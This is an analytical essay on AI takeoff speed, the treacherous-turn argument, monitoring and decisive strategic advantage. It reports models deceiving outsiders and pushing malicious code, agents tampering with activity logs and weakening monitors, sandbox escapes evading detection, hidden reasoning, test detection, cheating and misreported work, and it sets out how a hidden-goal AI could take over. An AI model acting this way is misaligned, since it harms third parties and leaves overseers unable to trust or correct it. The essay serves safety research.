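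Christiano later used AI revenue to test predictions of a fast takeoff. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a post from about 2023, he supposed that believers in a fast takeoff might expect AI to be earning anywhere from $10 million a year (ten people in a basement) to $10 trillion just before it happened. He guessed that large general-purpose systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. If the probability is spread evenly over the six tenfold steps in that range, passing $1 billion without a takeoff rules out a third of the prediction and passing $10 billion rules out half, starting with the versions in which AI comes out of obscurity.

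The history of technology provides a rougher check. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure stands at 600 units, has been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years' progress in five, which is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps were in trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear.

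One of these jumps was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The study's two AI trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, won a major contest in 2012. Neither trend contained a jump of even ten years' progress.

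The investigators picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so their counts are a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The implied risk depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Each trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years, which suggests a 1% chance per decade. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, and if every new generation of AI models counts as a data point, thirteen generations would have about a one-in-six chance of including one. On this evidence, a jump is a poor default assumption, but the risk is not negligible.

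Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that gradual progress caused some of the sudden jumps in technology. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew about as fast as an ocean liner, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes got steadily faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When one had the range to cross non-stop, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thought that somebody watching rocket speeds could have forecast a similar jump, which came with the first intercontinental missile flight in 1957. AI's practical effects could also jump if an ability has little effect until it passes a threshold.

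Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought several of these doubts together in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He described AI taking over a growing share of human tasks year by year, while individual systems become more general, more independent and able to plan further ahead. The first system that can do everything a person can would then appear among many others that already outperform people at most things. Serious safety problems should have caused smaller failures by then. Garfinkel didn't think early warning was enough, since people have seen climate change coming and still haven't dealt with it properly, but he thought they were much better off for having seen it.

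### From changed beliefs to changed priorities

People can doubt a jump without wanting to move effort away from it, but Garfinkel did connect the two in that interview, in July 2020. He said he found the classic arguments weaker than he once had, and that the newer ones mostly came down to a few recent blog posts. If the whole case for treating AI as an existential risk rested on those posts, he wouldn't have felt comfortable urging people to put millions of dollars into the field or change careers. He also worried that the effective altruism community was encouraging people to leave other good work for AI. But he still supported the growth of AI safety research and ranked it among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

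Google DeepMind's plan shows a change in priorities more directly, because it uses continuity to decide which problems can wait. For any risk, Shah and colleagues write, researchers can either start on it now or defer it until they know more about the capability that would cause it. A risk is a good candidate for deferral if it depends on capabilities that are not expected soon. Waiting helps because mitigations are much easier to design once people know how a capability arises, and because the worry may turn out to be unfounded.

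Shah and colleagues justify waiting by assuming *approximate continuity*, meaning no large discontinuities in general AI capabilities. DeepMind's methods therefore only have to cope with AI that could plausibly emerge over the next several increases in scale, not with arbitrarily capable AI. But if AI went in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think it very likely that they would have missed some major problem.

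The deferred risks include AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training), goals that drift as a system reasons or learns during use, and unfamiliar dangers from superintelligence. Self-improvement stays within the plan in a nearer form, with AI systems doing the same kinds of research as people, and so does the danger that a misaligned system sabotages that research. (The plan also assumes that developers keep building AI in broadly the present way.)

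Some surprises are tolerable, on three conditions:

1. They are *not too large*. A model does not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step, because the worst harms require complex plans and therefore reliable performance.
2. They are *not too frequent*. Developers can afford an occasional emergency effort but cannot run their safety work that way.
3. They are *not too general*. A leap in one skill does limited damage if weaknesses elsewhere still stop the system from completing real tasks.

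The evidence for these conditions was fairly good in 2025. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted a model's average performance on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's computing power. Performance on single tasks was less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one step. They describe two, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a puzzle designed to trip up language models, and each involved a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. They were more worried about discoveries made after release. If outsiders found a cheap way to make a model already in use much more capable, many people would gain capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

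The plan makes no assumption about speed in calendar time. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that automated AI research will cause what looks like a large jump in calendar time. They would still call this progress continuous, because the AI systems' work counts as an input and grows just as fast. The definition is coherent, but safety researchers work in calendar time, so this kind of continuity protects them less than the word suggests.

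Suppose a warning sign appears when AI is three doublings in capability away from being dangerous, and a defence takes 18 months to build. If capability doubles every seven months, the defence is ready with three months to spare. If it doubles every three and a half months, the defence is seven and a half months late, even though progress is just as smooth. DeepMind proposes using AI to speed up safety research too. If that halved the build time, the defence would again be ready in time. Deferring work on a defence is therefore safe only while safety research speeds up at least roughly in step with the rest of AI research. Shah and colleagues state this condition themselves, and say it is hard to predict which kind of research would gain more from automation in the longer term.

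### How strong the feedback has to be

Economists have a standard model of research that shows when AI improving AI becomes explosive. Ege Erdil and colleagues applied it to software in 2024, and Shah and colleagues use their version:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The *returns to research*, r, are λ divided by β. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

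Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so I = c × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is a software intelligence explosion. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. In practice, this means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that doubling research effort doubles the speed of research (λ = 1) and that the first doubling takes six months.

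| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | about 10 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 20 months |

The best data come from computer chess, for which Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range is about 0.54 to 1.12, so the estimate is weak evidence against an explosion and does not rule one out. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too limited to establish that the true values exceed 1.

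None of these numbers is an estimate for today's leading AI models. Chess programs are a narrow kind of software, and the growth model has errors in both directions. It assumes that progress depends only on thought, which makes growth look too fast because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. It also holds the number of chips fixed, which makes growth look too slow because companies keep buying more.

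The threshold r = 1 matters less than people often assume when they use it to separate dangerous loops from harmless ones. The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial speed-up, but not how large that speed-up is. If automation multiplied research effort by six, so that the first doubling took one month, a thousandfold gain would take about six months with r at 1.2 and about 21 months with r at 0.83. So even if r is below 1 and the explosion "fizzles", there could be very little time to correct mistakes.

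More recent work that Shah and colleagues cite estimates how fast technology or the economy would advance, instead of estimating r. In 2025 Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill put the chance that AI brings at least a century of technological progress within a decade at more than 50%. In another model from that year, world output could plausibly be growing by more than 30% a year in 2045. But the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add very little to US growth over ten years. AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive progress in the two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even 20% is too high for a planner to ignore, and DeepMind decided to prepare for an acceleration.

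### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that progress had sped up sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's newest models had gone below 0.8. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's uncertainty has dropped from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely options to choosing among 2.1.

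Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities once loss reached 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new pace, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

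Whether this was a discontinuity depends on what went into the models, and one explanation is fairly ordinary. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply that backlog of research and quickly use computing power it already had. The early figures fit this explanation. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about what the slow trend would produce in three and a half years, which suggests that OpenAI made most of its early progress by March 2023, when it released GPT-4, and then very little for a long time. If so, the kink is partly a delayed catch-up, and the sevenfold figure exaggerates how much the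 underlying pace has changed.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, two general capability indices showed no break in trend to match the one in loss. METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in all but one of its measures. The exception gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Both findings fit DeepMind's condition that surprises should not be too general.

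The condition that surprises should not be too large looks less likely to hold. Pachocki reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A modest drop in loss thus came with a striking change in what the model could do, much as planes suddenly broke the Atlantic record after years of steady improvement. The loss curve can show that a change is coming without showing which abilities will appear.

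The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has also been growing faster. Its doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated estimates. At that rate, task length grows roughly tenfold a year.

Recent speed-ups at AI companies do not prove that AI is now driving its own progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up just once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have been the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year later, though many people credited it to AI help with research. If so, these were two separate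 steps, and there is no sign yet of a loop in which progress keeps accelerating.

The obvious way to settle this would be to measure how much research AI does inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners revise any assumption of long timelines if AI comes to automate more than half of that research.

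METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to apply such a test from outside. METR's staff had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public has no reliable figure for the share of AI research that is automated, so outsiders cannot check whether the 50% trigger has been reached.

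### Gradual progress that is not slow

The forecast behind the dismissal has held up well. Weaker versions of AI came first and many people used them, whereas Good had expected AI to go from useless to overwhelming in one step. People who watched the inputs had reason to expect much of what followed. Delayed research and unused computing power can explain even the 2026 kink in OpenAI's loss.

The reassurance that some people drew from the forecast has held up much less well. One reader of Christiano's essay wrote that talk of a slow takeoff had usually come with a vague sense that there was no need to worry, because existing institutions would cope. That conclusion requires progress to be slow in calendar time, but continuous progress can still be fast. The people closest to the technology no longer assume that they will have enough time. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities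 for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits would be pointless if safety work could be relied on to keep pace by itself. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

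Defenders of the continuity argument can fairly reply that they never promised safety. Christiano expected a few chaotic years, and Shah and colleagues planned for acceleration from the start. Defenders can add that a limit on loss is possible only if progress is continuous, since nobody can agree to stop at a threshold if capabilities jump past it. Gradual progress also gives researchers real systems to study and lets them use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

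This reply is a convincing defence of what they wrote, but it justifies giving less weight only to the version of the concern that requires a sudden jump. The version that requires a fast loop of self-improvement has become more plausible since 2018, so anyone who discounted both because jumps are rare has underestimated the risk. Most of the remaining protection depends on people noticing an acceleration and acting in time, and loss is an imperfect warning sign. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within an agreed limit on loss while its models became much better at AI research.

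## Hidden misalignment when progress is gradual

If AI improves gradually, its faults should show up while they are still small enough to correct. This reassurance matters most for the treacherous turn, in which an AI shows no fault until nobody can stop it.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom presents the treacherous turn mainly as a story. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI has goals that differ from what its makers want.
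2. It understands its situation well enough to expect that they would change it or shut it down if they found out.
3. While it is too weak to resist them, the best way to serve its own goals is therefore to behave as they wish.
4. An AI that shares its makers' goals also behaves as they wish, so they cannot tell the two apart by watching behaviour.
5. Either kind of AI does better in tests as it gets smarter, so its makers grow confident and give it more freedom.
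6. Once it is strong enough that resistance would fail, the AI with different goals has no reason to hold back, and it acts on them.

None of these steps requires AI to improve quickly. Speed still matters because an AI may go through a stage when it can try to mislead people but can't yet do it well, or doesn't yet realise that a failed attempt would give it away. This stage could last days or not happen at all after a sudden jump in capability, but with gradual progress many systems would spend months or years in it while millions of people used them.

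Critics often complain that no evidence could count against the treacherous turn argument, since we would expect a treacherous AI to behave well too. The case for discounting the treacherous turn under gradual progress is easier to test, because if it is right, people will see failed attempts at deception first.

### Why people expected a warning

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* on 6 August 2019, Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley and later first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, said he could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people. He would be very surprised if that happened before anyone had noticed such deception in a less harmful case. He gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. His strongest reason was that he expected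 AI to develop gradually.

The interviewers asked whether people might mistake a failed deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah thought that an AI visibly withholding information would prompt an investigation, but he admitted he had no particular argument why people couldn't miss it. Garfinkel made much the same prediction in his 2020 interview. In a forum discussion afterwards, a reader asked him to imagine an algorithm that picks posts for a social network and makes users depressed to keep them online, except when the company's engineers might notice. Garfinkel doubted that such a system would ever develop long-term schemes. The reader also asked, more generally, whether an AI would do something alarming before it was smart enough to know that it shouldn't cause alarm, and thought nobody could be very confident either way.

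Shah himself raised the objection, in a 2019 comment on Adamczewski's analysis, that a visible fault may be hard to fix and the system may be useful enough that people keep it anyway. He still expected people to cope, but mostly because of a general faith in humanity, and he wanted a more concrete account of how they would.

Both men gave less weight to the treacherous turn because they expected gradual progress, but neither concluded that work on AI safety should stop. There is no known dated statement from a researcher or organisation that dropped work on deception for this reason.

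The reassurance has four links, and it fails if any one of them does:

- Weak systems attempt deception.
- People notice the attempts.
- They find the cause.
- Their fix also works on stronger systems.

If each link has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 66%. At 80% each, it falls to 41%.

### Clumsy attempts came early

At the end of 2025, tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines leading models before release, showed little sign of spontaneous deception. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the institute's researchers had found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted.

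A more serious case followed in July 2026. UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) called this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

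Mythos 5 deceived outsiders to complete an assigned task, whereas Shah and Garfinkel had expected AI to deceive its overseers. OpenAI has reported behaviour closer to what they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of work inside the company. The agents' written reasoning still made clear what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

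So the first link has held, although the faults people have seen may not be early forms of the treacherous turn. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said that most current examples of scheming looked to him like a model playing the evil AI of science fiction or defending values that are arguably good. He argued that developers might train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so one would expect a model to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world makes sense only for an AI with much longer-term goals. However, Shah knew of no argument that ruled out short tasks producing such goals. If he is right about the examples, they show that models will deceive, but they reveal little about whether any model has a hidden long-term plan.

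### Monitoring is getting weaker

People noticed all of these attempts, sometimes by luck. In another cyber test, which UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert at the institute. UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some.

Developers can also search old records. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that should have been sealed off, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for similar cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them all. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that there were not many obvious cases, but weaker evidence against subtle ones, which the reviewing model might also miss.

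Most monitoring now works by having one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how this kind of oversight could degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

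One of their experiments measured how often a model could escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, without setting off an alarm. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded in 45% of its attempts, 凤凰网 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so if every other run counts as an attempt, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because the researchers had told the model to try, the experiment measured its ability to avoid detection, not its inclination to do so.

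Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. UK AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve only problems that take up to about six minutes, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved some that take about 40 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot check steps the model never writes down. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

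### What test awareness changes

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in UK AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

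This weakens the second link because developers rely heavily on tests to find faults before release. If a model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is testing it, passing those tests is little evidence about its goals, as in step 4 of Bostrom's argument. Its failed attempts at deception would then happen mostly in ordinary use, where people watch less closely. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour.

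The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 has hidden goals, or even that its suspicion changed its behaviour. An honest model would also notice that a situation looks contrived. Nor does the figure show that the model can tell tests from real use. An AI planning a treacherous turn has to recognise when it is not being tested, and constant suspicion does little to help it do so. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, and the two were equally common, its suspicions would be right only 52% of the time.

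In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour by varying whether the model was told about the evaluation. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs it began with an extra sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% without it to 53% with it. peralice called the results very tentative, since they came from a few days' work, and the test covered only one environment. The sentence may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

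Anthropic had earlier tried the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. It suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by damping the internal signals that go with that awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the experiment, the model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and misaligned behaviour stayed rarer than in two older models that Anthropic had not altered this way. This is moderately good news, since it suggests that the model was not avoiding deception merely because it thought it was being tested.

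It is unclear whether the same is true of newer models. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a definite choice by Mythos 5.2. It judged that this had happened in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had said little or nothing about how awareness changed those choices. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results. Counting how often a model mentions tests would not settle the matter, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness.

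### Finding the cause

The July incident is the best test so far of whether people can work out why a model misbehaved. A simple explanation, based on Mythos 5's written reasoning, is that the model thought the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If so, it made a factual mistake, and clearer instructions might fix the problem.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test in a simulation for UK AISI to check this explanation. Mythos 5 again often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistake about what was real therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

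This result is relevant to one of Bostrom's less familiar scenarios. He wrote that an AI expecting its successor to have similar goals might not mind being shut down, and might malfunction in a way that leads engineers to a comforting but false conclusion. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 was doing this, but its stated reason would have misled investigators just as much if they had accepted it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thought it was in a simulation.

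Investigators can now examine a model's internal workings as well as what it writes. In 2019 Shah predicted that AI would become easier to interpret as it learned concepts that people also use, and he imagined researchers finding a neuron that detects deception. Something like this has begun to work. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal workings indicated that the model knew its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive as it took them. So the third link has held in part, because investigators could reject a false explanation, but they have not published a full account of what in the model's training led it to attack.

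### Whether a fix carries over

Training has made some faults much rarer. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, puts that model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. The later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's behaviour tests, but better than nearly all the company's earlier models. Yet Mythos 5 was the model that attacked real people in July. UK AISI's test was unusually permissive and measured something different, so the two results are compatible. Still, good scores across several generations did not rule out a serious failure in a new setting.

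Models released since then have behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations that investigated the incident disagree about whether training improved the models or the models have become better at recognising tests. If training improved them, the fourth link is holding, but if they have become better at recognising tests, the fault may still be there and the second link has weakened.

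peralice's work on Fable 5.2 gives some support to the more worrying explanation. The model cheated in about 10% of runs across a whole set of planted temptations, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem and that the remaining cases were errors by the automatic grader. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, and that the grader had been right. Fable 5.2 also exploited a genuine flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, and seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. The improvement was therefore largest on tasks that looked like traps.

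Whether developers look for lasting fixes also depends on their incentives. In a forum discussion of Shah's 2019 interview, one critic argued that machine-learning researchers tend to try random fixes until something seems to work. Shah replied that they do this when little depends on the result, and that people would take a danger seriously once it was very bad and clearly real. So far, his other remark from 2019 describes events better. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers still cannot guarantee that their models will behave as intended, yet companies are giving these models longer tasks and more independence.

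The hardest part of the fourth link remains untested. Shah said in 2026 that AI will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that safety methods will have to keep working across that change. An AI that knows where that point lies could wait until after it to act. No experiment on today's models can reproduce this situation exactly, because they are too weak to take over. Shah still thinks researchers can make progress in advance on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee an AI whose arguments people struggle to follow. But he doesn't consider the good behaviour of current models much evidence that researchers will succeed.

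### How far the reassurance still goes

Shah and Garfinkel were right that gradual progress would bring visible failures before a catastrophe. The first link held. The second held well enough for these incidents to become public, but it is weakening. The third has only partly held, and there is little evidence that the fourth will hold when it matters most.

Early warnings raise the overall chance only modestly, because all four links have to hold. If each link has a 90% chance, becoming certain of the first raises the overall chance from 66% to 73%. If confidence in the fourth then falls to 50%, the overall chance drops to about 40%. Gradual progress is still a reason to think a treacherous turn is less likely than after a sudden jump. But this reassurance depends on successful research on monitoring, on the causes of deception and on whether fixes last, so it is a poor reason to neglect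 that work.

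## One project far ahead of the rest

People who expect AI to improve gradually often doubt that any company, country or AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because close rivals could unite against a leader that became threatening.

Kokotajlo (2019) began *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* by paraphrasing this position, which he had heard several times. It holds that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so the future should look like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many factions that trade with each other and steal each other's technology. Kokotajlo did not name the people he had heard it from, but said they often cited Christiano. The closest dated, first-hand example is a 2017 essay in which Baumann expected no single agent to be in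 control and gave technical work on controlling AI less weight partly for that reason. No researcher or organisation is known to have said that they dropped work on decisive advantages because progress would be gradual.

### Why a short lead might be enough

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution "but 10x-100x faster". He still put at least a 30% probability on one project or AI being able to take over the world if it chose to. He thought a misaligned AI inside the leading project might take over, or a project with an aligned AI might use its strength to help the United Nations ban unauthorised projects. Human conquerors were not his main worry.

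Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had a military advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier equal to at least 400 chess rating points, which is enough to win about 90% of the time. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough if it becomes 100 times faster. Leads that short are common in technology.

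One reader pointed out that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon have run out of fuel because the trade and industry it relied on did not exist yet. Readers also raised the American invasion of Afghanistan, which failed politically despite a roughly 30-year advantage in weapons. The 30-year figure is therefore a rough guess, and it is probably too low if taking over the world includes governing it afterwards.

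Kokotajlo argued that one project could get ahead even if it produced only a small share of new ideas, because it could use every public idea as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets would therefore have the most ideas to work with. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, since people and institutions would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors or governments would fund a secretive project for several years, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind.

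In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead and is still six months ahead midway through takeoff. He equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But at the speeds he assumed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial era.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

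A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that he had made a bigger mistake. He had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as though it were a lead measured in time. The two are related as follows:

lead in time = ideas the leader has and the follower lacks / ideas the follower gains per year

When everybody innovates ten times as fast, a given stock of secrets is worth only a tenth as much time.

He pictured two identical cars on a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if each project relies only on its own discoveries. Progress that everyone shares is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly while both cars move much faster, so the gap in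 seconds shrinks a lot.

Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead. By Kokotajlo's 30-year standard, a decisive lead is 3,000 ideas. Suppose the pace then rises tenfold.

| Situation | Ideas the follower gains per year | Lead in ideas | Lead in time | Share of a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 100 | 300 | 3 years | 10% |
| After it, if nobody shares anything | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 years | 100% |
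| After it, if most progress is shared and the leader adds 100 secret ideas | 1,000 | 400 | about 5 months | 13% |

Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs from 30 years to 3, but if most progress is shared, it also shortens the project's actual lead by almost as much. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

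So the original argument works only if the leader makes and keeps a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo still guessed that 30% of the research that matters would be enough if one company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example, a leader that adds 30% of the field's 1,000 new ideas a year to its lead would need nine years to gain the missing 2,700. At a hundred times the old pace, it would need about eleven months. This makes his guess plausible at the fast end of his range but doubtful at the slow end.

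### Companies and countries

Kokotajlo kept two of his premises: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive in a world moving that fast, and that such leads are common. He also still thought a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because spying would not speed up as much as AI research. But he was no longer confident that a leader could keep its lead.

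Christiano had raised a different objection to the same step. A project that hoards its inventions earns less money, so it can buy less computing power and fewer of other people's inventions. It should therefore fall behind rivals that sell theirs. Another reader replied that companies can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

But Christiano's doubts were about companies. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. His agreement surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought they disagreed about states too. A government can tax a whole economy to pay for a secret project, so it does not have to sell the results.

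The remaining disagreement was partly about size. One reader noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would need roughly 17 doublings to match the rest. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often capture large ones. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, he had less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income, and three years later he ruled it. Kokotajlo therefore imagined a company, probably already controlled by its own AI, gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and trickery rather than war.

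### Outgrowing everyone else

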